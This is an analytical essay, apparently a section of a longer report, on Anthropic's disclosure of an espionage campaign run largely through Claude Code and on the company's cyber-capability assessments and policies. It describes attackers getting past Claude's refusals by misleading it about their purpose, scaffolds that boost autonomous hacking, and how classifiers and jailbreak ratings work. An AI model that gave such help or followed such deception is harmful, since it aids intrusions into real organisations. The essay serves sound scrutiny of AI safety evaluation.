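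A familiar technique can still uncover an unknown flaw, and Anthropic says that Claude discovered vulnerabilities in the targets' systems. It does not say whether these were published flaws that the victims had not fixed, mistakes specific to one organisation's website, or zero-days in widely used software. The answer would matter a good deal for the Cyber Operations entry in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also does not describe the victims' defences. It calls the victims high-value targets and mentions major technology corporations and government agencies, but even organisations like these can have neglected servers.

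It is also unclear how much of the planning Claude did. In one passage, Anthropic says Claude broke a complicated attack into smaller tasks and gave them to other instances of Claude. In the next paragraph, Claude is an "execution engine within a larger automated system", while separate software keeps track of the attack, controls the move from one phase to the next and combines the results. If the second description is more accurate, people had written much of the long-term planning into the framework in advance. Opus 4 had been weak at long plans in Anthropic's tests, and such a framework would do much of that planning for the model. The campaign could then have succeeded with a model no better than the one Anthropic had tested. That would still not fully justify the tests, because Anthropic had promised to allow for an attacker's scaffold.

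Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out large attacks like this one. Klein's remarks give some reason for doubt, since a novice would first need the framework, which he considered the hardest part. But someone who has built one can give it away or sell it, much as the British seller sold ransomware.

### Criticism from outside

Several security researchers objected that they could not check the report. Companies that describe an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence. A specialist who writes as djnn made a similar complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack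 paper mounts*. The article contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group it linked to China, which did include indicators.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may have been enough for defence, but it left the public with nothing to verify. Publishing the indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. An internet address can help a victim confirm a break-in, but it does not show whether Claude or a person chose the next step. Outsiders would need the records of Claude's work to determine that. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for this kind of information: which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools,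 where the model had failed, and how often people had to intervene.

Other critics broadly accepted the account but found the results unremarkable. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked like "a hybrid model" and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but considered it alarming that AI had largely directed their sequence. Anthropic published no comparison with older automation that would show how much the attackers gained by using AI.

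Four of the 30 attempted break-ins succeeded. It is unclear whether that rate is low for this group, because nobody has published how often it succeeds without AI. If each attempt takes the operator only a few minutes, a low success rate may be good enough. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the AI's autonomy was probably overstated, but he counted the low success rate among the details that made Anthropic's account believable.

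Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, had a more fundamental doubt. He refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Some evidence counts against this view. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack with an OpenAI model. Michael Coates, a former chief information security officer who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. These results make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they don't confirm any particular intrusion.

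Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does gain something from the story. Its report ends by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence, and Graham told Congress that many of the world's largest cybersecurity companies already use Claude. He also used the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released open models.

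Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to doubt the report's adjectives, and perhaps its percentage, more than the existence of the campaign. The company also admitted that spies had used its product for up to two weeks before it noticed, which it had little reason to invent. If Anthropic did exaggerate what Claude could do, the gap between the campaign and the company's earlier assessments of its models is smaller, so someone who regards the report as marketing cannot also use its strongest claims to prove that those assessments were too low.

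Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it strange that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American product when it could have built something in private, and she suspected that the attackers wanted people to notice. Graham said they used an American model because American models were the best available. If Saade is right, the operation may have been partly a demonstration, and it would be weak evidence of what the group could do when trying to stay hidden.

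### Corrections and later accounts

On 14 November, one day after publishing its shorter post, Anthropic corrected its description of the AI's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original wording overstated the speed perhaps a thousandfold. The passage was meant to show that no human team could keep up, and the revised rate still supports that claim.

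Graham's testimony in December supplied most of the later detail, including his statements about failed attempts and the lack of new techniques. He testified under oath, which adds some weight, but his account came from the same company and relied on the same investigation. Members of Congress described the operation more cautiously than Anthropic had. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release announcing the hearing, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), calls it "partially autonomous". Klein had told CyberScoop much the same in November, describing the campaign as "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

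MITRE has since added an entry for the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue. The entry attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" group, a little more cautiously than Anthropic did. It also matches each reported action to a technique in the catalogue, which supplies one of the things djnn had found missing. Every technique in the entry cites Anthropic's report, so the entry is not a second investigation. Its summary goes slightly further than that report by describing Claude Code as performing the whole sequence, from reconnaissance to data theft, at approximately 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at only a handful.

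Academic writers have relied on the same report. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says that GTG-1002 "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", and takes its facts about the operation from Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) calls the campaign "a qualitative change" and cites Anthropic's report in a footnote to support this.

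## The dispute over Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after it detected the espionage campaign and six weeks before it disclosed the campaign publicly. In the system card, Anthropic reported that red teamers, specialists who deliberately attack or misuse a system to find out what it can do, had found Sonnet 4.5 "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". In November, Anthropic described attackers who had used Claude Code with a model older than Sonnet 4.5 "largely autonomously" at nearly every stage of real intrusions.

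"Mostly" and "largely" mean much the same thing, so one of these statements seems to be wrong. Few cases from 2025 support the charge of understatement so directly, since both statements come from the same company and concern successive versions of the same product.

### The argument on LessWrong

As soon as news of the attack came out, baybar, a user of the online forum LessWrong, argued in *baybar's Shortform* that anyone who read Sonnet 4.5's system card would have concluded that such an attack wasn't possible yet. But the attack happened before Sonnet 4.5 was available, so baybar reasoned that the attackers must have used an earlier model, presumably Opus 4.1 or possibly Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 did better than any previous Claude model on Anthropic's cyber tests, so baybar concluded that it was probably even more capable of such an attack and that Anthropic had underestimated it.

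From this, baybar concluded more broadly that people will keep discovering a model's abilities for months or even years after its release, and that a dangerous jump in ability could go unnoticed at launch.

The inference from the older model to the newer one is reasonable. Test scores are an imperfect guide to real attacks, but a model that did better on almost every cyber test is probably not worse at carrying them out. The timing is more of a problem, because Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 card after the campaign. The determinations in force during the attacks were those for the Claude 4 models in May and for Opus 4.1 in August. The complaint about the Sonnet 4.5 card is a separate one, that Anthropic published a description of its newest model that its own investigators had reason to doubt.

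A commenter replying to baybar accepted that the card was probably accurate but did not find this reassuring. The attackers had relied on ordinary open-source tools that are not hard to learn, and the commenter argued that a model that can run them competently is dangerous even if it cannot match the best human hackers. The commenter also thought that convincing deceptive emails, though they sound less impressive, were probably a greater threat to real security than competent use of scanning tools.

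This reply defends only the "advanced" half of Anthropic's sentence. A model unable to conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced" operations can conduct neither kind, so a technically basic but mostly autonomous campaign would still contradict the red teamers' finding, at least if Sonnet 4.5 could have done the same work.

In another reply, a commenter pointed out that Anthropic had detected the campaign before it published the card, so it may have considered the campaign when writing the card and decided that it did not count as mostly autonomous. The commenter still agreed that the card "undersells" the model. They also quoted the Cyber Operations entry in Anthropic's policy, which they called very vague but read as describing more sophisticated attacks than this one.

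Anthropic would have some trouble using that last defence, because it called the campaign "highly sophisticated" in its own report. It may have meant how the campaign was organised, since the report also describes the tools as commonplace, but the policy entry does not specify which kind of sophistication counts.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered this argument directly, so readers have to infer its position from its documents. It came closest in its November post, where it wrote that it had predicted these capabilities would develop but that the speed at which they had done so at scale "stood out". It also cited Claude's false findings as an obstacle to "fully autonomous" attacks. That is a weaker limit than the one in the card, where Anthropic said Sonnet 4.5 could not work even mostly autonomously.

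### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's policy requires a comprehensive assessment of a new model if it is "notably more capable" than its predecessors, defined as either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources behind a model's performance) or six months of accumulated improvements in getting results out of a model. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 did not meet this standard and relied mainly on automated tests. It still ran a large set of cyber tests and observed no loss of performance from refusals, so the scores should reflect what the model could do.

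Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier Anthropic models on public tests. Anthropic tested it on 37 puzzles from Cybench, a set drawn from hacking competitions. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post that accompanied the release, reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of the puzzles when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9 percent for Sonnet 3.7, released in February. Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely to solve a puzzle in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten.

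To test for the more serious risks, Anthropic used 23 private challenges it had developed with Irregular, which were meant to be much harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. Each challenge had a difficulty rating from 0 to 10, and those rated 9 or above counted as expert level. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on medium and hard challenges, and its success rate on expert-level ones was close to zero.

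Those results are averages over single attempts. In the accompanying post, Anthropic argued that running a test many times "better captures the behavior of a motivated attacker", and that even models several generations old performed impressively when tested this way. Yet it scored the private challenges, which were meant to reveal the gravest risks, by the method it considered less like a real attack. Repeated attempts might not have changed the expert-level result, but the published figures don't show whether they would have.

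The cyber ranges resembled the espionage campaign most closely. On each simulated network, the model had to break in, move through it and steal critical data. Anthropic gave each model five tries and counted a network as a success if the model obtained at least one critical asset. At least one Claude model succeeded on four of the networks, including a 30-machine network with outdated web software on which no earlier Claude model had succeeded. On five other networks, no model obtained anything.

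Anthropic saw those five failures as evidence of "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish, and judged that this gap significantly reduced the risk of catastrophe. It based its overall conclusion about catastrophic risk on these test scores and the red teamers' feedback.

The sentence that baybar quoted came from the red teamers and is the least documented evidence in the cyber chapter. Anthropic did not report how many red teamers there were, how long they worked, what software they gave the model or how they defined "mostly-autonomous". The tests on the simulated networks have published results, which are considerably less reassuring than the sentence because a model that can steal from some networks without help already has part of the skill the attackers needed.

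### Thirty targets and a low chance of success

Both documents can be true if the attackers had a low success rate. If they had an independent 10 percent chance of breaking into each of 30 organisations, for example, they would break into three on average. They would have about a 96 percent chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9^30) and about a 35 percent chance of breaking into at least four, the upper end of the reported figures.

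A red teamer who tried the same model against one of those organisations would see it fail nine times out of ten, and might fairly report that it could not carry out the attack. But the model was good enough for spies who needed only a few useful victims.

The same arithmetic applies to the range results. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on a given network will fail five times in a row about 59 percent of the time. If Anthropic gave a model five tries on each of the five networks where nothing worked, all 25 tries failed, which would happen only about 7 percent of the time if the model had a 10 percent chance on each try. The model's chances on those networks were therefore probably lower than the 10 percent assumed for the campaign, but the results don't rule that figure out.

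Real organisations also differ, so an average success rate of 10 percent could mean a small chance against every network, or near-certain success against three neglected ones and no chance against the other 27. Another of Anthropic's tests, CyberGym, suggests how uneven such chances can be. It measures how well a model finds flaws in real open-source programs. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 discovered previously unknown flaws in 5 percent of the projects with one trial each and in just over a third with 30. If every trial had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 30 trials would find flaws in about 79 percent of the projects. The shortfall implies that many projects had no flaw the model could find.

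The assumption that attacks succeed or fail independently is also doubtful for the campaign, because every attack went through the same framework. A fault in that framework could have spoiled all the attempts, and a weakness shared by several targets could have let the attackers into all of those targets. Such links would leave the average at three but raise the chance that every attack would fail.

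The calculation shows that a handful of break-ins is compatible with a model that usually fails. It cannot explain the 10 percent, because that figure roughly matches the result. Much of that success may have come from the attackers' framework or their own judgement. The attackers also faced real defenders, while the test ranges lacked the active defences of a real network, as Anthropic acknowledged in a separate comparison of its models. For that reason alone, the campaign should have been harder than the tests. Either the victims had left an easy way in, or the attackers' system could do more than the tests had shown.

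### The scaffold that Anthropic left out

The tests and the campaign differed in more than the difficulty of the targets.

| | Range tests of Sonnet 4.5 | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 4.5 | An earlier Claude model, which Anthropic did not name |
| Software around the model | A command line with standard hacking tools | A custom framework connected to standard hacking tools |
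| People's part | Basic instructions about the goal | Choosing targets, reviewing findings and approving the main steps |
| Targets | Nine simulated networks | About 30 real organisations |
| Results | No critical asset on five of the nine | A handful of confirmed intrusions |

Human approval matters here because the two documents may use "autonomous" in different senses. On the simulated networks, a model had to complete the whole attack without anyone approving each stage, whereas in the campaign people approved the main steps. If so, Anthropic could say without contradiction that Claude did most of the work in September and that Sonnet 4.5 could not run an attack from end to end. But Anthropic did not define the term in either document, and a reader of the card could not have known that "mostly-autonomous" excluded an attack in which the operator spent a few minutes approving hours of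 machine work.

The difference in software is a more serious problem for the card. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 on its ranges with the Incalmo scaffold, which turns a model's high-level choices into working attack steps. In an earlier study, Anthropic reported that none of six language models could complete a multistage attack on any of ten simulated networks without Incalmo. With it, models succeeded on nine of the ten. All six at least partly succeeded on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax.

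Results on the Equifax network also show how far a scaffold can compensate for a weaker model. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5, working from a command line, with the much older Sonnet 3.5. Without the scaffold, Sonnet 3.5 never found the machines it was supposed to attack and stopped on the grounds that its environment was too restricted. With the scaffold, it extracted data from 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 identified a well-known flaw from 2017, wrote a working exploit for it and reached the databases without any scaffold. However, it succeeded in only two of five trials, and it took at least two files in the run that Anthropic described.

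Anthropic left the Incalmo scaffold out of its tests for the Sonnet 4.5 card because the models had improved. This was useful for showing progress, since it revealed that the new model no longer needed help with some tasks, but it was a poor way to estimate what a capable attacker could achieve. Anthropic had promised to allow for an attacker's scaffold and already knew how much difference one could make, yet it used failures without Incalmo as evidence that the risk was low.

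Testing without Incalmo was partly excusable, because the researchers had built some of its tools with these particular networks in mind, and Anthropic noted that Incalmo would need new tools to threaten real ones. A test with Incalmo might therefore have overstated the danger as much as a test without it understated the danger. The spies' framework, however, worked against at least a few real organisations. Testing with a reasonable imitation of that framework, or reporting results both with and without Incalmo, would have given a better idea of what was possible.

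Anthropic warned of this problem in general terms in the card, writing that looser limits on computation, better scaffolding and repeated trials might already amount to "a sizable overhang", meaning ability that existing tests do not capture. In July, writing about the Claude 4 models, Anthropic had also described AI as approaching human-level offensive skill in some scenarios. Anthropic therefore did not present its models as harmless. But a reader who took the overhang warning seriously would have had to discount the unqualified statement about the red teamers in the same chapter, and Anthropic did not connect the two.

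Anthropic hasn't named the model used in the campaign, so nobody outside the company can compare that model's test scores with what it did for the attackers. Anthropic also hasn't published any test of Sonnet 4.5 with the attackers' framework or a similar one. Such a test would probably settle more of the dispute than further reading of the two documents.

### What Anthropic could have known by 29 September

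If Anthropic detected the campaign between 13 and 17 September, its ten-day investigation ended between the 23rd and the 27th, before the system card appeared. Someone at Anthropic very probably knew by then that Claude Code had done a great deal of work in real intrusions.

The people who wrote the cyber chapter may not have known about the campaign. A threat intelligence team investigated it, while the red teamers tested the model before its release, perhaps several weeks earlier. The teams may have been slow to share information, or the chapter may have been nearly final when the news arrived. Ten days may also have been long enough to count the targets but too short to work out what share of the tasks Claude had done.

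Anthropic also had an understandable reason not to mention the campaign in September, since it was notifying victims and working with the authorities. But it could have softened or removed one sentence about the red teamers without revealing anything about the ongoing investigation. If the authors did know about the campaign, they presumably thought the sentence was still accurate, as the second commenter on LessWrong suggested. That is hard to reconcile with how enthusiastically Anthropic described the AI's independence six weeks later.

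Neither the card's chapter on cyber capabilities nor its section on the malicious use of Claude Code mentions the campaign. Anthropic issued a revised edition on 10 October, around two weeks after the ten-day investigation would have ended. The only listed change was a correction to an author's name in a footnote.

The accompanying post makes Anthropic's silence about GTG-1002 a little more conspicuous. On that page, dated 3 October, Anthropic cited the data extortionist and a group that had spied on telecommunications infrastructure as signs of an "inflection point". The spying appears to be the attack on Vietnamese telecommunications companies from the August misuse report, since Anthropic did not list telecommunications among the sectors that GTG-1002 attacked. Anthropic therefore treated misuse as evidence about capability in the same week that it released Sonnet 4.5, but it used older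 cases and left out GTG-1002, the strongest one.

None of this shows that Anthropic deliberately withheld evidence to make its new model look safer. It had a more ordinary motive for waiting, and the accusation draws on a report that Anthropic itself published in November. Still, a company that expects the public to rely on its system cards should correct them when it learns something important. The cyber chapter was already an incomplete account of what attackers could do with Claude models when it was published.

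### What a finding of higher capability would have changed

If Anthropic had decided in September that Sonnet 4.5 could conduct mostly autonomous attacks, its policy would have required little in response. The policy set no threshold for cyber capabilities, and Sonnet 4.5 was going to have ASL-3 protections anyway.

Those protections would have done little against hackers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), written for the release of Opus 4, describes measures against people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main measure is a set of classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block information useful for making such weapons. Anthropic supplements them with slower, later checks and offers rewards of up to $26,000 to anyone who finds a general way around them. It also hires firms to watch criminal markets for such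 methods and vets customers who need a version without the classifiers.

Anthropic had in mind an attacker with basic scientific training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to produce a weapon. To test an earlier version of the classifiers, it invited the public to extract the answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. That is decent evidence about a determined amateur chemist, but it has no bearing on a professional espionage group that wants a model to operate a network scanner.

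If baybar was right that the attackers used Opus 4.1, they used a model that already had ASL-3 protections. Raising Sonnet 4 to ASL-3 would not have closed the gap in protection either. ASL-3 also includes stronger security against model theft, but the attackers had no need to steal a model they could use through ordinary accounts.

Anthropic had other defences against hackers, and the card includes tests of them. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5, when given Claude Code's usual instructions and reminders, refused every openly malicious coding request in the test and about 96 percent of those in which the user had hidden the malicious purpose in a file. Sonnet 4 did almost as well. The tests covered three categories of requests to write or improve malicious code. None covered a user who claimed to be a legitimate security tester and directed the model against somebody else's network, which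 was closer to what happened in September.

A cyber version of the ASL-3 classifiers would have been harder to design. Few ordinary customers need help with nerve agents, but defenders and attackers both scan networks and look for flaws. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to be better at several of these tasks so that defenders could use it, and in the same tests it counted refusing defensive work as a failure. Sonnet 4.5 completed about 92 percent of such work, compared with 79 percent for Sonnet 4, and strict blocking would have reversed much of that gain.

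A different finding might still have led Anthropic to release the model first to selected security firms, as its policy allowed, or to build stronger detection of automated attacks before the release. It strengthened its detection only after the campaign, when it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on an early warning system for autonomous attacks. If it had done so in response to the Claude 4 tests in May, it might have caught the spies sooner. A harsher verdict on Sonnet 4.5 could not have helped catch them sooner, because Anthropic had already banned their accounts by 29 September.

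## How Anthropic's cyber determinations changed after the disclosures

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, less than two weeks after it disclosed the espionage campaign. In the system card, Anthropic cited that campaign and the earlier extortion case as signs that attackers had begun to use models "in the wild". It described the espionage as "in part automated by AI", which was more restrained than the description in its report that month.

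The two cases did not change Anthropic's conclusion. It believed that Opus 4.5 "does not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", almost the same wording it had used for the Claude 4 models in May. Discussing the misuse, it said that the threat might change as models became more autonomous, and that it might then have to reconsider its tests and safeguards. The cyber chapter did not address whether either case showed that an earlier model was more capable than its system card had suggested.

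### Old tests and a new reason for having no threshold

Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 thirty attempts at each hacking challenge, as it had done in May, instead of averaging single attempts as it had on Sonnet 4.5's hardest challenges. On the public Cybench puzzles, Opus 4.5 solved an average of 82 percent in one attempt, compared with 60 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model before release, including its cyber capabilities.

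Parts of the chapter seem to come from the May card with little revision. Anthropic reported "the first successful solve of a (non-assisted) network challenge by a Claude model", although it had announced the same milestone six months earlier. It described 15 web challenges but gave results out of 13, and 4 network challenges but gave results out of 6. These slips suggest that Anthropic did not rethink its tests much after the two campaigns, though they don't make the verdict wrong.

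The new chapter has no counterpart to the sentence behind the dispute over Sonnet 4.5, which said that model could not conduct mostly autonomous operations. Anthropic did not say whether it had changed its mind or had not repeated the exercise.

Anthropic also stopped using "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" as informal labels for its two cyber threat models, although the threat models stayed close to the May versions. The first again refers to a "substantial" increase in small attacks, which is a lower bar than the September wording. The second is that AI could enable poorly resourced states to operate like the most advanced hacking groups.

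Anthropic changed its main reason for having no cyber threshold in the Opus 4.5 card. In its policy, it had pointed to the value of strong cyber models for defenders. In the card, it instead stressed its doubt that any single cyberattack would be catastrophic, meaning it would kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No past attack had done either.

That explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI had based its two cyber levels on harm of about the same size. The restriction to single incidents also leaves out the combined harm of many small attacks, which the extortion case brought to mind. Anthropic estimated in May that small attacks already cost at least $100 billion a year in total. A crime wave that doubled this cost would add at least another $100 billion a year, even if no single attack was catastrophic under the card's definition.

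### The policy drops its cyber entry

In the system card for Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" (quoted in *Special edition*, a newsletter about AI; lifearchitect, 2026). This means that the model's scores were so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic added that internal testing had revealed abilities that these evaluations did not capture.

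*Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was especially good at finding the kinds of weakness behind major cyberattacks. According to Cyber Security News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Released with Improved Cybersecurity* (2026), the model had found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in open-source programs, without specialised tools or a custom scaffold. An elaborate framework therefore cannot explain these finds, though it could explain some of the results of the 2025 espionage.

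Anthropic gave cyber risk its own heading among the release conclusions for Opus 4.6, which it had not done for Opus 4.5. It still released the model to the public, with the same ASL-3 protections as before.

Nineteen days after that release, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which removed the Cyber Operations entry altogether. The new policy has four thresholds:

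- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- helping better-resourced groups to make new ones
- opportunities for AI systems to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security

Hacking appears only indirectly, for example in Anthropic's plans to protect its models from theft. The changelog calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and does not list the removal of the entry.

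Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers the same four risks. In an appendix, Anthropic assigns monitoring of AI-assisted cyberattacks to its threat intelligence research and explains how it chooses priorities. It looks for harms that are large and likely, and to which AI clearly contributes. It gives less weight to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It puts more emphasis on prevention where early warning signs are hard to get.

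Anthropic does not apply these criteria to hacking in the appendix, but they partly support leaving hacking out, because no cyberattack has yet been a catastrophe by Anthropic's standard and misuse reports provide early warnings. The exception for changed patterns is harder to reconcile with the omission. Three months earlier, Anthropic had cited two real campaigns and written that the threat might change as models improved, and by February it had a model that exceeded its tests. Anthropic should at least have explained why this was not a specific reason to expect a change.

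In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi noted that cyber was "fully gone" from the policy and asked, "Perhaps because it would pass every test?" The suspicion is reasonable, since Opus 4.6 had just saturated the tests. But the rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and there is no comparable sign that the models had mastered those. A general decision to focus on fewer risks explains both removals more easily.

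Anthropic has not announced a cyber threshold in the revisions that followed, which Anthropic (2026) summarises on the policy's web page. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research, 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews, and 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. None of the summaries mentions hacking. Anthropic also has separate documents for meeting legal requirements such as those of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and these could contain a cyber threshold even if this policy does not.

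### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and its terms restricted them to cybersecurity work.

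Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It judged that catastrophic risks remained low in the four areas the policy covers, and added that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would remain low even after a general release. The policy would therefore have allowed Anthropic to sell the model. Five days earlier, in version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic had clarified that it could take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them.

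The old policy might have led to much the same result. Its Cyber Operations entry included the option of a phased or selective release, and Mythos Preview clearly matched one of the entry's examples, the discovery of zero-day exploit chains. Anthropic took that option less than two months after deleting the entry, but now entirely at its own discretion, and thezvi had complained that the new policy contained nothing that could stop a release.

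Anthropic based the restriction on what the model did in testing. It did not cite the misuse of earlier models among its reasons in the passage that explains the decision. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, gives the scores of Mythos Preview and its predecessors:

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking puzzles solved in one attempt | 89% | 100% | 100% |
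| CyberGym: known flaws in real software reproduced in one attempt | 51% | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox: attempts that made at least partial progress towards an exploit | not given | 15.2% | 84.0% |

In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview received crashes that Anthropic had already collected from one version of the browser and had to turn them into working attacks. It gained full control of the program in 72.4 percent of its attempts. Nearly all of these successes relied on the same two flaws, and the rate fell to 4.4 percent when Anthropic removed them.

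Outside testers also ran Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, where results are easier to compare with real intrusions. It was the first model to complete one private range. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network that the testers estimated would take a human expert more than ten hours. They concluded that, without human help, it could attack small business networks with weak security, no active defences and little monitoring. The model failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems, and it found no new way to exploit a properly configured, fully updated system. Its performance was still improving as the testers let it process more text, so these results are a lower bound.

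Anthropic reported these results in a separate chapter from the evaluations under its policy. The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had included cyber tests in those evaluations, even though the policy set no threshold for them. Strictly speaking, Anthropic no longer makes a cyber determination, because its policy doesn't describe any cyber capability to judge a model against. A later misuse report can contradict what Anthropic writes about a model's abilities, but it can't show that the model passed a cyber threshold in the policy.

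### Safeguards without a threshold

Anthropic relied mainly on choosing who could use Mythos Preview. Classifiers monitored the partners' activity but did not interrupt it, since the partners were doing security work. According to *Section 3*, Anthropic planned to block clearly harmful requests and most high-risk ones in any future generally available model with similar skills.

Anthropic released its next major model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in risky fields, including cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards removed, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

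In a later post, Anthropic described the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers distinguish:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block until it can limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
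| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

Much of what Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign belongs in the first two categories. The operators got that help by misleading Claude about their purpose. If the new classifiers work as intended, this kind of lie will be less useful, because Anthropic blocks penetration testing for ordinary users even when it is legitimate.

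This protection burdens defenders, because Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Accepting such refusals is a considerable change from September 2025, when Anthropic counted them as failures.

The boundary between high and low risk also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it is more willing to let Fable 5 find flaws that those models can find too. If competitors' models improve, a task can move to the lower-risk category even though Fable 5 has not changed.

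Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its draft scale for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that bypass a model's safeguards. It rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Because the scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, it is a poor guide to a model's total capability.

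### Two explanations for the changes

One interpretation of these changes is that Anthropic was tacitly admitting it had underestimated its 2025 models. Most of the support for this comes from the Opus 4.5 card, in which Anthropic cited both campaigns, promised to do more against cyber misuse even without a threshold, returned to thirty attempts per challenge and left out the red teamers' sentence. Anthropic might well have made these changes if it had lost confidence in the September card.

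However, Anthropic openly conceded in November only that attackers were using its models and that this could become more dangerous, not that the models had been better at hacking than it had thought. It also released Opus 4.5 to the general public with its usual cyber determination, which is hard to explain if it had just discovered a serious error in its assessments. Building good classifiers takes time, so the delay before the stricter safeguards does not prove that it had found no such error. But Anthropic could have kept Opus 4.5 from the public by not selling it, as it did with Mythos Preview.

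The other interpretation is that Anthropic responded to a real increase in its models' capabilities. The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cards support this much more directly. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose from 51 to 83 percent, and the Firefox result rose more than fivefold from one model to the next. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete attacks that every earlier model they tried had failed to complete. Anthropic also introduced its strictest measures with its most capable models, citing those models' abilities as the reason.

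Anthropic added most of its 2026 safeguards because its models had become more capable, but that doesn't show that the 2025 assessments were right. Anthropic could have underestimated a model in September even if the one that followed in April was far more capable. The outside tests of Mythos Preview imply that earlier models could not finish certain attacks alone, but they did not measure what those models could do inside the spies' framework, with a person approving the main steps.

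A model's score can also change because of how it was tested. Opus 4.5 solved 82 percent of the Cybench puzzles in its own card and 89 percent in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic used a different selection of puzzles and probably different settings, so the gap is not evidence that it had understated the model's ability. But the gap is a reason not to treat any single published score as the limit of what a model can do.

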